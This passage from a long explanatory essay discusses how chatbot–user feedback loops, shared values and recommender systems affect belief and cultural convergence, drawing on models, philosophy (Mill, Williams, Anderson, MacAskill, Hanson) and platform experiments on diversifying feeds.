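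To see when the loop gets out of control, suppose the chatbot becomes more confident by one unit. Each user's confidence then rises by λ₂, and each user passes λ₁λ₂ back to the chatbot. With N − 1 users, the chatbot gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units, although nobody has measured anything new. The extra confidence grows with every trip around the loop if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With N = 101, there are 100 users, so the loop grows if both weights are above 0.1. The table shows what happens on either side of the threshold if only the users make measurements. It expresses each user's confidence as the number of measurements that would justify it.

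| Round | Measurements made by all users | Confidence per user, weights of 0.05 | Confidence per user, weights of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 500 | 6 | 33 |
| 11 | 1,100 | 14 | 2,271 |
| 21 | 2,100 | 27 | 2.3 million |

With weights of 0.2, each user is more certain by round 11 than all the measurements together would justify. By round 21, one more measurement counts for less than a two-millionth of a user's belief, because new evidence arrives at a steady rate while the weight of the old evidence multiplies.

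### How wrong is a locked-in belief?

Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the shared belief has no chance of settling on exactly the right number, though it could still settle very close. In the example with weights of 0.2, the users' final error is typically about 6% of the error in a single measurement. They end up roughly as accurate as if they had averaged everyone's measurements from the first three rounds and then stopped measuring.

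The result is much worse if the early errors are shared, because separate errors mostly cancel out. Suppose the users are measuring a temperature, and all their thermometers read 2 degrees too high for the first three rounds, then become accurate. Without the loop, the error would shrink towards zero as accurate readings accumulated. With the loop, the users' estimates would stay about 1.7 or 1.8 degrees too high, however long they continued.

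The threshold also depends on how trust changes with the number of users. If both weights stay at 0.1, a chatbot with 100 million users exceeds the threshold by a factor of a million. But if the chatbot divides a fixed amount of trust among its users, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to give the chatbot's claims more than their full stated weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so the example with 101 members can't show that real chatbots are above the threshold.

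The assumption that people count the same evidence twice has some support. Zollman describes an experiment in which people failed to discount repeated information properly. In other experiments, many people followed the majority of their contacts, especially if they knew little about who was connected to whom. Chatbot users are in a similar position because they can't see where an answer came from. However, people in three-person groups came fairly close to ideal reasoning, and participants in cascade experiments sometimes trusted their own evidence over the crowd's choices, which gave everyone after them new information.

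The model also assumes that trust survives mistakes. Qiu and colleagues extended the proof to trust that changes slowly, but only if it stays high enough to keep the loop growing. A user whose cake collapses after following a chatbot's advice may trust it less next time. People can also check facts elsewhere, and developers can train chatbots on problems with verifiable answers, which adds information that didn't come from users' opinions. These protections are weaker when mistakes take longer to show, as with the effect of a diet over thirty years.

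### Simulated opinions and real chats

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. They used it to simulate 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarized these people's views and sent them the summary. On all four topics, which included population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion.

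This shows that such a loop can remove disagreement, but it is weak evidence of lock-in. The simulated people received no new evidence, so the team couldn't test whether they would resist it. Most of the topics were also matters of judgment with no known correct answer. And because one model simulated everyone, some of the convergence may have come from that model's own tendencies, as when two AI systems turned very different pictures into lighthouses and cathedrals.

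The team looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, mainly those related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a newer version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an older one.

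The results were mixed. The variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the team could test, but for one of those changes, some other measures gave unclear results. When the team followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for factors such as language and time, all six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

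Even a clear decline would be weak evidence about error, because the measure tracks which subjects people bring up, and a person who asks about fewer subjects may have more accurate beliefs about them. People may also use a new version for different things, such as more coding and fewer debates. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why the drops occurred and call for randomized experiments.

### Independent evidence and live alternatives

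Correcting a factual mistake depends on two kinds of variety that the usual diversity measures don't capture. One is independence, meaning that people's errors have different causes. If N people make equally good estimates and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

fully independent people. With 1,000 people and no correlation, that is 1,000. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 10, and adding a million more people would hardly change it.

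The other is the presence of live alternatives, which are rival answers that somebody is still testing or using. An abandoned theory in an unread journal is easier to revive than one that nobody ever proposed, but it produces no new evidence until someone revives it. Zollman's doctors all remembered the new drug after they stopped prescribing it, but this didn't help their patients.

A community can have a lot of total variety but neither of these, or have both with little total variety. We can see this by comparing three imaginary communities of 1,000 doctors in 1975, before anyone had shown that bacteria cause ulcers.

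| What the doctors believe | Effective number of beliefs (1/HHI) | Is anyone testing the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 999 blame stress, and one suspects bacteria and runs experiments | 1.0 | Yes |
| 500 blame stress and 500 blame bacteria, but nobody runs experiments | 2 | No |
| Equal numbers believe in 50 different causes, none of them bacteria | 50 | No |

Only the least varied community is running a test that could correct the mistake. That test depends on one researcher, who might retire, run out of money or fail to convince anyone. A second laboratory working on bacteria would help a great deal, although the effective number of beliefs would still round to 1.0.

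The same applies to feeds. Ten news sites that rewrite one agency report count as ten outlets in a concentration index, but they supply only one piece of evidence. Three newspapers that each send a reporter supply more, even though they score as less diverse. A ranking system could therefore show people more outlets without making them better at spotting an error, or show them fewer and do little harm if those few investigate separately. Chatbots raise the same problem, since models from different companies tend to give more similar answers than people do. If their errors on a question have a correlation of 0.5, asking twenty of them is worth slightly less than asking two equally accurate, independent experts.

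## Can moral mistakes be corrected if values converge?

Doctors who compare two drugs can count how many patients recover. People who disagree about slavery or about killing animals for food have no such count, because they also disagree about what to count. The case for variety therefore needs more premises for values than for facts. It comes mainly from four philosophers, John Stuart Mill, Evan Williams, Elizabeth Anderson and William MacAskill, and it runs roughly like this:

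1. A society can do serious wrong while most of its members sincerely believe they are acting well.
2. Present-day societies are probably doing so.
3. People discover such mistakes by hearing dissenters, trying other ways of living and listening to those who bear the costs.
4. If values converge, there are fewer dissenters to hear and fewer other ways of living to compare.
5. If the shared values also become entrenched, the mistakes could last indefinitely.

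None of the four defends the whole list.

### How likely is an undiscovered wrong?

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, notes that the Romans thought themselves civilized because they had given up human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Almost every other society has had moral blind spots this serious, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first without any.

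If moral questions have right answers and values change without tending toward them, today's values are no more likely to be right than Roman ones. The worry about correcting moral mistakes therefore remains even if, as a skeptic could argue, past societies look wrong only because we judge them by today's values.

Williams's other argument is arithmetic. Suppose someone is 95% sure of each of fifteen judgments, such as that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, or that the US imprisonment rate is not. If the judgments are independent, the chance that all fifteen are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%. So a person can be confident about each practice and still think it more likely than not that at least one is terribly wrong.

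The result depends heavily on whether the judgments are independent. The chance of a catastrophe would be only 5% if all fifteen were right or wrong together, but 75% if no more than one could be wrong. Williams leans towards the higher figures because many possible mistakes are opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. The percentages are only illustrations, but they show how quickly small doubts add up.

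Williams recommends faster intellectual progress and institutions that can change course easily, but does not conclude that society needs a wide spread of values. The progress the article describes ends in agreement. In one example, a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer can design a net that spares them. This knowledge does not help the dolphins until someone combines it and the fishermen, or the legislators who regulate them, accept the result.

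### Dissent and experiments in living

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic account of why agreement can be dangerous. In the chapter on thought and discussion, he considers three possibilities. The accepted opinion may be false. It may be true, but people who never hear it challenged repeat it without acting on it, as he thought most Christians did with the New Testament's teaching on wealth. Most often, the accepted opinion and its rival each contain part of the truth, so even a mostly mistaken opinion can be worth hearing. Mill thought Rousseau was further from the truth overall than the admirers of civilization whom Rousseau attacked, but that Rousseau had noticed what they had missed.

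Mill extended the argument from opinions to ways of life. He thought people should be free to try "experiments of living", as long as they don't injure others, so that everyone can see how different lives turn out. He worried that people of different classes and trades had come to "read the same things, listen to the same things", and that people who go long enough without seeing diversity lose the ability to imagine it.

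His evidence for this was poor. His main cautionary example was China, which he described as stationary for thousands of years, and he expected Europe to go the same way. Since then, mass schooling and broadcasting have given people far more in common, yet many countries have abolished slavery, given women the vote and stopped imprisoning people for homosexuality. Shared reading and listening did not prevent those changes, though they may have delayed them.

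Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, uses the abolition of slavery to illustrate how people can discover better norms by reducing bias and by experimenting with ways of living. According to the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she found that settling the question of slavery took many years, a variety of people, and action as well as talk, because debate among white philosophers was not enough.

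The experiments continued after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and every other post-slavery society tried out systems of free labor, and how freed people contested the terms. A planter might have judged such a system by how much sugar the estate produced, and a freed worker by whether she could leave, keep her family together and farm her own plot. If nobody had asked the workers, a system that gave them these freedoms but produced less sugar would have looked like a failure.

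Anderson therefore wants variety in who takes part. She argues that systematic bias is more likely to be overcome when everyone affected can help set up an experiment and interpret its results. A society with many schools of moral philosophy could still exclude some of those people.

### What takes the place of a cure rate?

Most people believe that humanity learned something when it rejected slavery. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how anyone can know this without assuming that current beliefs are right. She proposes judging the process that changed people's beliefs instead of the result. A change that came from correcting bias or comparing alternatives people have lived under is more likely to be an improvement than one that came from fashion or force.

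This test isn't neutral either, because it assumes part of the moral conclusion. A slaveholder who thinks enslaved people's judgment counts for nothing will also reject the demand to consult them. Still, the test assumes less than the full claim that slavery is wrong, and many slaveholders would have accepted a similar rule in court, that nobody should judge their own case.

The test works less well for those who can't speak up for themselves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that many oppressed groups won better treatment through persuasion, protest and strikes, which chickens can't use. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. Vegetarians published freely in many countries during that growth. If factory farming is a serious wrong, then a serious wrong grew even though people were free to consider the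 alternative.

The argument also depends on what a moral mistake is. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, so a whole society can agree on something false. Convergence is most worrying on this view. But even if there are moral truths, they may not spread more easily than falsehoods. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that moral progress isn't a random walk, because the best arguments do influence people, but he called this influence "a weak force". If economic interests favor a worse value more strongly than good arguments favor a better one, the better value will decline.

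Some realists treat historical agreement as evidence that people are discovering moral truths. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* stresses that this argument needs a genuine history of how the agreement came about. Forethought offers several explanations for agreement that don't involve moral truth. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The spread of liberal values could likewise be a historical accident, a product of industrial economies, or a result of pressure to conform for the sake of trade and peace.

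Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think. Williams accepts that this view would defeat the argument about undiscovered wrongs, but it may not. Someone can hold a value because of a false belief, or hold one she would give up if she met the people it harms. Many anti-realists would call either a mistake by her own standards, and meeting people who live differently could help her find it.

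On this view, however, people who correct their moral mistakes may still end up with different values. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. People who set out from one spot in different directions are still close together after ten meters but may be far apart after a hundred miles. So an anti-realist has no reason to see lasting disagreement as a failure, and little reason to fear agreement that everyone would still endorse after reflection.

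### Values that nobody can dislodge

A moral mistake is much more serious if later generations can't correct it. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) therefore focuses on "value lock-in", in which one value system, or one set of them, persists for an extremely long time. As Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* explains, the possible causes he identifies include a world government, a dominant AI that follows fixed rules, and early space settlers who write the rules for everyone after them.

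MacAskill's alternative is a "morally exploratory world" with free speech, fairly free migration and local experiments such as charter cities, which have their own laws. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he says the core idea is to let the best societies win out over time through individual free choice.

Free choice is another substitute for a cure rate, with a weakness similar to that of Anderson's test. Suppose two towns are alike except that one pays higher wages because its farms treat animals cruelly. If people move for the wages, the crueler town grows. We can learn from migration what suits people who can move, but little about the interests of animals, prisoners or future generations.

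Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that real moral pluralism means tolerating closed-minded and cautious communities too, and that MacAskill shows little sensitivity to people who seriously disagree with him. People who find MacAskill's aims repugnant may resist, especially since nobody authorized him or his movement to legislate for humanity. An earlier post in the series, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, disputes his claim that societies are easy to change at first and rigid later. If values rarely become that rigid, convergence is less dangerous.

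Lock-in can happen without convergence, as one of Williams's examples shows. In 1861, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Too few states ratified it. Americans were about to fight a civil war over slavery, but their disagreement would not have made the amendment any easier to repeal. Williams recommends laws that are easy to change, such as ones that expire unless people who have lived under them renew them.

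### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson worries about a single world culture for a different reason. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to natural selection acting on behavior that people copy from one another. He thinks variety and selection were strong enough relative to the speed of change for this process to work three centuries ago, but no longer are.

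| | About 300 years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety between cultures | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | One dominant elite culture across the world |
| Selection | Frequent war, famine and pandemics | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in fertility are the main pressure left |
| Change in the environment | Slow, with population doubling about every thousand years | Fast, with the world economy doubling in under twenty years |
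| Change within cultures | Peasants reluctant to change | Admired activists pushing for large changes |

Hanson concludes that shared norms are becoming maladaptive, and his main example is falling fertility. His term "cultural drift" covers more than the random drift in models of prestige. It also includes predictable changes, where people return to older inclinations that selection once held in check.

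Hanson's thesis is about norms that are hard for individuals to change alone. He thinks variety and selection still work well for behavior that individuals can easily change, such as technology and business practices. Songs and films seem to belong in that group. A streaming service could therefore halve the variety of its music without affecting the process he worries about, unless the music carries shared norms.

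The thesis is also about whether a culture survives, which is a separate question from whether it is morally right. An empire that enslaves its neighbors can be highly adaptive. Hanson lists more democracy and leisure and less war and dominance among the changes that may come from weaker selection, and many people would call these progress. He replies that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something in the long term needs their culture to last. This is a good reason to care about survival, but it doesn't show that the surviving culture is morally better.

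*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If groups like the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as intended. Hanson replied that people who value their own culture should want to prevent its replacement, and that the fall of a global culture could be widely destructive. Both concerns are reasonable, but protecting current values from competitors is almost the opposite of keeping them open to correction.

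The forecast is uncertain. Hanson notes that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling in number about every twenty years. At that rate, 300,000 people would become almost 10 billion in three centuries. But a group that grows this much may not keep its norms, and a commenter in the same discussion suggests that liberal branches could split off and become the majority.

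Cultures can also correct errors without dying out. Britain gave up slavery, and people who learn how a disease spreads can change their habits. Reasoning works best when people can see a harm, trace its cause and agree on a remedy. It is less reliable when the harm builds up over generations, as Hanson fears with low fertility, or when a norm affects what people recognize as harm. Even so, reasoning has a clear advantage over restoring the old selection pressures. Hanson acknowledges that reviving poverty, war and disease would do severe harm, and that dividing the world into small insular groups would greatly reduce innovation.

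### When agreement is progress

The rejection of slavery is the standard example of moral correction, and also an example of convergence. If half of a society accepts slavery and half rejects it, the effective number of views is 2. The number falls to 1 if everyone comes to agree, whether they accept slavery or reject it, so a measure of diversity doesn't show whether the society has corrected its mistake.

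Mill thought one could almost measure human well-being by the number and importance of the truths that nobody disputes anymore. He considered growing agreement healthy when the shared opinion was true but dangerous when it was false. To keep people from holding settled truths mindlessly, he wanted teachers to present the objections as forcefully as a real opponent would. A society can study the arguments for slavery this way without practicing it.

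Some variety consists of cruel practices that have survived. The United States had a greater variety of labor systems in 1850, when slavery was still legal, than in 1870, and nobody should want that variety back. Mill held that experiments in living must not injure others, which would rule out a slave plantation.

Cultural variety alone also did little to end slavery. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2* (2022) notes that many cultures had no slavery. But the historian Christopher Brown, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, says that no lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery existed before the British movement of the 1700s. He infers that abolition was not inevitable. Forethought points out that the movement then spread around the world partly because Britain put pressure on other countries. A process test like Anderson's would therefore give a mixed result, since the movement began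 through learning but spread partly through force.

If successful moral movements are this rare, it may help to have many separate societies where one could start. Suppose each society has a 1% chance per century of producing one. With 10 societies, the chance of at least one movement is about 10%, and with 200 it is about 87%. This is a good argument for variety between societies, but it assumes that the number of societies matters more than the number of potential reformers. If only the number of reformers matters, merging the societies changes little. Close ties between countries also help a movement spread once it has started.

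Moral reform doesn't need many dissenters at the start. If 30% of people in one country oppose a cruel practice but can't publish or meet, and 1% in another oppose it but can print pamphlets, petition the government and bring victims to testify, the effective number of views is 1.7 in the censored country and 1.02 in the free one. Yet the free country seems more likely to end the practice. A tiny minority can still fail if most people conform, so it helps to win over a small community first. In MacAskill's main example of moral reform, the agitator Benjamin Lay inspired abolitionism among his fellow Quakers.

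Legal protection for dissent doesn't guarantee an audience. Anyone may post on a social network, but the ranking affects who sees the post. A new cause, like an obscure song, has little engagement data, which could keep it out of most feeds. But moral outrage attracts engagement, so the same ranking could bring a small protest to many people, along with posts defending the practice it opposes.

### From songs to values

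The weakest step in the argument is from taste in music and film to moral alternatives. It relies on assumptions that could each be false: that a narrower range of works means people encounter fewer unfamiliar ways of life, and that, as a result, fewer people question accepted practices and fewer argue against them.

Genre is a poor guide to the first link. Ten films from ten genres could all portray the same kind of family as normal, while ten crime dramas from ten countries could present different views of honor, loyalty and the police. The effective number of genres is 10 for the first set and 1 for the second, although the second has more moral variety. Rao–Stirling diversity could reflect this only if researchers measured the films' similarity by the lives and values they portray.

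Art can show people lives they would otherwise never see. Williams suggests that a significant part of art and literature helps people understand their options and what those options involve. Before the American Civil War, readers could learn about slavery from the autobiographies of people who had escaped it and from Harriet Beecher Stowe's huge bestseller *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852). A novel that popular concentrates reading on fewer books, but it may do more to change minds than a thousand novels with a few readers each.

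Works with small audiences can also help people correct moral mistakes. A minority newspaper, film festival or music scene lets people who doubt the majority's values find one another and develop their arguments together. If a recommender drew that audience towards the mainstream, dissenters could lose a place to meet, even if none of the works were about politics. A recommender could instead help create such a place by finding a scene's few hundred potential fans.

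Mill and Williams argue for a link between culture and moral understanding but don't measure it. *Do Music Preferences Reflect Cultural Values?* found a match between musical tastes and cultural boundaries, but this is only indirect evidence of that link. A shared history could produce both the tastes and the values, and the study doesn't show that changing people's music would change their morals.

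The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources didn't measurably change political attitudes, which is a reason to expect small effects, at least in the short term. Some of the content in that experiment was openly political, unlike most thrillers, but a story might influence people who would resist an argument.

Researchers could test this more directly by recommending films about unfamiliar ways of life to randomly chosen viewers for a year or more. They could ask viewers to describe a moral position they reject in terms its supporters would accept, and to name practices in their own society that might be wrong. Measuring only whether viewers come to agree with a particular view wouldn't be enough, since propaganda could achieve that too.

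News feeds and chatbots affect people's exposure to other moral views more directly than music does, because people use them to read and ask about right and wrong. If a feed rarely shows what prisoners or slaughterhouse workers say about their lives, its users miss the kind of testimony Anderson considers important for correcting bias, even if they listen to varied music.

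## Can recommenders be changed to preserve variety, and at what cost?

A platform can try to preserve variety by spreading similar items out, reserving space for unfamiliar ones, ranking by a goal other than predicted engagement, or letting users turn the ranking off. Companies have tried all of these on real services, often with little loss of engagement. But the methods act on different levels of diversity, and one that increases diversity at one level can reduce it at another.

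### Two heist films and a documentary

The best-known way to vary a list is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998 for search results and text summaries. The software fills the list one place at a time, each time picking the remaining item i with the highest value of

λ × relevance(i) − (1 − λ) × (similarity of i to the most similar item already picked)

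where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on relevance.

Suppose the predicted relevance to a viewer is 0.90 for one heist film, 0.85 for another and 0.60 for a documentary. The heist films are 90% similar to each other and 10% similar to the documentary. With λ = 0.7, the more relevant heist film ranks first. For second place, the other heist film scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 and the documentary scores 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39, so the documentary ranks second. This lowers the average relevance of the top two from 0.875 to 0.75. If λ were above about 0.76, the other heist film would rank second instead.

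Deezer uses MMR to pick the groups of similar artists behind each user's five "Daily Mix" playlists, according to *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (Delcluze, Briand and colleagues, 2026).

MMR makes each person's list more varied, but it can also make different people's lists more alike, as in the four-user example. If half of a platform's users get two heist films and the other half get two documentaries, reranking could give everyone the top heist film and the top documentary, because the formula doesn't include what other people see.

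### When more variety cost engagement

In *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption*, Chen, Chan and colleagues (2024) randomly gave users of a large music-streaming service either its standard video recommendations or a more varied selection. Across all users, consumption didn't become more varied, and people clicked on marginally fewer days. But among active users, who account for most of the service's use, each 1% increase in the diversity of recommendations raised the diversity of consumption by 0.55%, with no change in how much they consumed.

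The software predicted active users' tastes more accurately, which probably explains the difference. It can use a long history to find an unfamiliar video that a person will like, but when the history is short, its "diverse" recommendations are closer to guesses.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, compared several methods on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users, in tests that lasted 3 to 13 days and involved more than ten million people. One method, a form of exploration, sometimes lowered a category the user watched a lot and raised a less familiar one that the user seemed likely to enjoy. Another divided each video's score by the average for its category. For example, a film clip that scores 0.50 in a category averaging 0.45 gets 1.11, while a drumming video that scores 0.30 in a category averaging 0.20 gets 1.50. The drumming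 video ranks higher because this user likes it much more than most people do. The remaining method worked much like MMR, keeping similar videos apart within any run of ten.

| Change compared with the normal feed | Exploration | Correction for category average | Spacing out similar videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition within a short run of videos | −1.6% | −3.3% | −4.6% |
| Categories shown to each user over the test | +0.8% | +3.4% | −0.2% |
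| Likes | −0.01% | +0.4% | +0.7% |
| Comments | +0.2% | −0.4% | −0.8% |
| Average time on the platform | −0.02% | +0.1% | +0.02% |

Spacing out similar videos reduced repetition the most, but it mostly reordered the same material, and users saw slightly fewer categories over the whole test. Correcting for category averages increased the variety in users' feeds, and people spent no less time on the platform. These figures describe individual users, so they can't show whether users became more alike.

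These tests may also have been too short. In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), industry researchers cite a YouTube experiment that diversified the home page. More users watched at least one video a day, and the increase grew over more than four months. Aridor and colleagues found that engagement also rose on Netflix as viewing became less concentrated, although nobody there was trying to add variety.

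### A trial for the obscure song

Exploration means showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them. It is the most direct remedy for the loop that trapped the obscure song, which scored 0.20 with four likes from ten listeners, while the hit scored 0.296.

One solution, Thompson sampling, ranks each song by a random draw from its range of plausible scores instead of by its best estimate. The obscure song has so little data that its range is wide, and it draws a higher number than the hit about 10% of the time, so it gets roughly 100 of the next 1,000 listeners. If 40% of them like it, its score rises to 46/130 = 0.35 and it overtakes the hit. If only 10% do, the platform has lost about 20 likes out of 300, or fewer if it updates the scores along the way. Knight found that random errors can help listeners. Thompson sampling also adds randomness, but concentrates it on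 the items with the least data.

Ordinary experiments with recommending new videos measure the harm when those videos fail but miss much of the benefit when they succeed, because a good video that the test group discovers also becomes popular with the control group. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore divided both the users and the videos on one of the largest short-video platforms, so that 5% of users, for example, might see only their own 5% of the videos. In the test group, the platform reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive reactions, it had to compete for the other places.

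The number of videos that then earned more than 100 positive reactions within a week rose by 119%. The number that earned more than 10 million within three months rose by 54%, so the trials also found future hits. The difference between the groups kept growing, partly because creators in the test group made more videos that found an audience. This is rare experimental evidence that ranking affects production, but it measures the number of successful videos, not how much they differed.

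Su and colleagues also tested a version of Thompson sampling in the main ranking system for six weeks. Users responded positively to videos on 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily.

Exploration doesn't always lead to variety, however, because it can reveal a new kind of content to show someone repeatedly. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which a platform promoted short videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75%, and use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Many users liked celebrity videos more than the software had predicted, so it kept showing them more of those videos.

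### Ranking by satisfaction

Platforms can also change what their rankings optimize for. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that five of seven platforms at a workshop were already surveying users about individual items, with questions such as whether a post was worth their time. Because few people answer, the platforms train models to predict the answers. One platform's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Even so, when Facebook added such predictions to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

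Some changes of this kind reduce engagement at first but increase it later. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. According to Sigerson and colleagues, such reversals are rare and occur mostly in particular cases, including changes to content quality. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. If a company finds that more variety reduces engagement after two weeks, it therefore can't assume that the loss will disappear.

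None of these goals includes variety unless users want it. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from the tweets people most wanted to see, the feeds contained fewer tweets from the other political side. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that weights posts by the user's answers to a 57-question survey about personal values. This system could make feeds differ more from person to person, but someone who values tradition above all might get a narrower feed than before.

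### Posts that both sides like

Bridging-based ranking promotes items that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose a platform has 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing users. Sixty left-wing users and no right-wing users like post A, while 25 from each side like post B. Post A wins on total likes, 60 to 50. A simple bridging rule would score each post by its likes from the side that liked it less, so B would win 25 to 0. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2020 Facebook study in which comments that attracted a politically diverse audience tended to have much higher quality. Twitter used a similar approach to choose which user-written fact-checks to display.

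In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, a feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage reduced the index of polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. Promoting constructive posts without demoting others had no clear effect. Replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value also had no clear effect, and it reduced time spent on X. Averaged over all five alternative feeds, use changed by less than 0.4 minutes a day on each platform.

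Bridging can show each side more of what the other thinks, but it also gives both sides the same posts, which reduces between-user diversity. It also puts new moral causes at a disadvantage. In the 1750s, a pamphlet against slavery would have done badly under any rule that required approval from slaveholders. A platform that used bridging for everything could calm arguments while hiding the minority views that a society needs to correct its mistakes, so the method seems better suited to fact-checks and comment threads than to a whole feed.

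### The switch that few people use

The European Union requires platforms with more than 45 million users there to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling (European Commission, *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online*, 2025). How easy the option must be to find is still in dispute. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes Meta's auditors, who found the option on Facebook "directly and easily accessible". *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes an October 2025 case in which a Dutch court disagreed. Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections.

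The court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice, and Meta changed the apps in January 2026. An appeal court upheld nearly all of the ruling in March, and Meta then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. By the end of July, the European Commission had not issued guidance on what the option should look like. The Commission has also made a preliminary finding against TikTok's "highly personalised" recommendations, but as part of a case about addictive design, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

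Giving users an easy way to switch feeds may add little variety. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use the ranking controls, and that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of its algorithmic feed. If 3% of users moved to a feed 20% more varied, the average feed would become 0.6% more varied. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Similarly, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use optional reminders to take a break.

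A feed without profiling isn't necessarily more varied, either. The variety of a chronological feed depends on whom a person follows. In the simulation of Netflix, a list of the most popular items, which also needs no profile, made viewing much more concentrated. Platforms also lose more from these feeds than from the other alternatives. People whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

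### Quotas for local culture

Other rules govern what people are offered. In 2018, the EU revised its Audiovisual Media Services Directive to require that European works make up at least 30% of on-demand video catalogues and be displayed prominently. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 goes further by also covering how services rank programming. As Karadeglija (2026) explains in *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes*, services must "clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming", including works in French and Indigenous languages.

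Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, still has to decide what that means in practice. Karadeglija's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026) reports that the CRTC said in August 2026 it would proceed, even though the dispute had helped to end trade talks with the United States, but had not set dates for the proceedings. Those requirements therefore had no effect to measure yet.

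Quebec passed its own law in December 2025. It lets the province set minimum levels of French-language content for services such as Netflix and Spotify (BNN Bloomberg, *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content*, 2025). The law also covers smart TV makers and leaves key details to later regulations, according to Blakes' *Bill 109 Passes*. It had no start date when the law firm Cassels described it later that month in *Quebec Passes Bill 109* (2025).

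A local-music quota can increase or reduce variety, depending on how a service meets it. Suppose 100 foreign songs each have 1% of plays, so the effective number of songs (1/HHI) is 100. A new rule then moves 30% of each foreign song's plays to local songs, which share them equally. If the service promotes three local songs to everyone, the effective number falls to about 29. If it matches listeners with 300 lesser-known local songs, the number rises to about 192, with the same 30% local share.

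### Who chooses the variety?

Every method here requires someone to decide which differences count. MMR needs a measure of similarity, bridging needs a definition of the two sides, and a quota needs a definition of "local". The definition of "local" greatly affected the figures for French listeners on Deezer. A company that varies genres may ignore political variety, and a government that sets quotas may favor the industries with the best lobbyists.

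Public broadcasters also run recommenders, under a legal remit that voters can debate. They can accept somewhat lower engagement, as the French public radio station FIP does by playing mostly little-known artists. But a public recommender would still reflect its editors' idea of good variety, so it is more useful as one source among several than as a model for the rest.

A related objection is that adding variety is paternalistic, since someone who wants to hear only folk music harms nobody. But platforms have to choose some order, and ranking by clicks isn't a neutral choice. Exploration is also easier to defend than most interventions, because each listener gives up very little and everyone benefits from what the platform learns. The objection is stronger when the benefit goes mainly to society, as with the added news that reduced polarization but worsened users' experiences.

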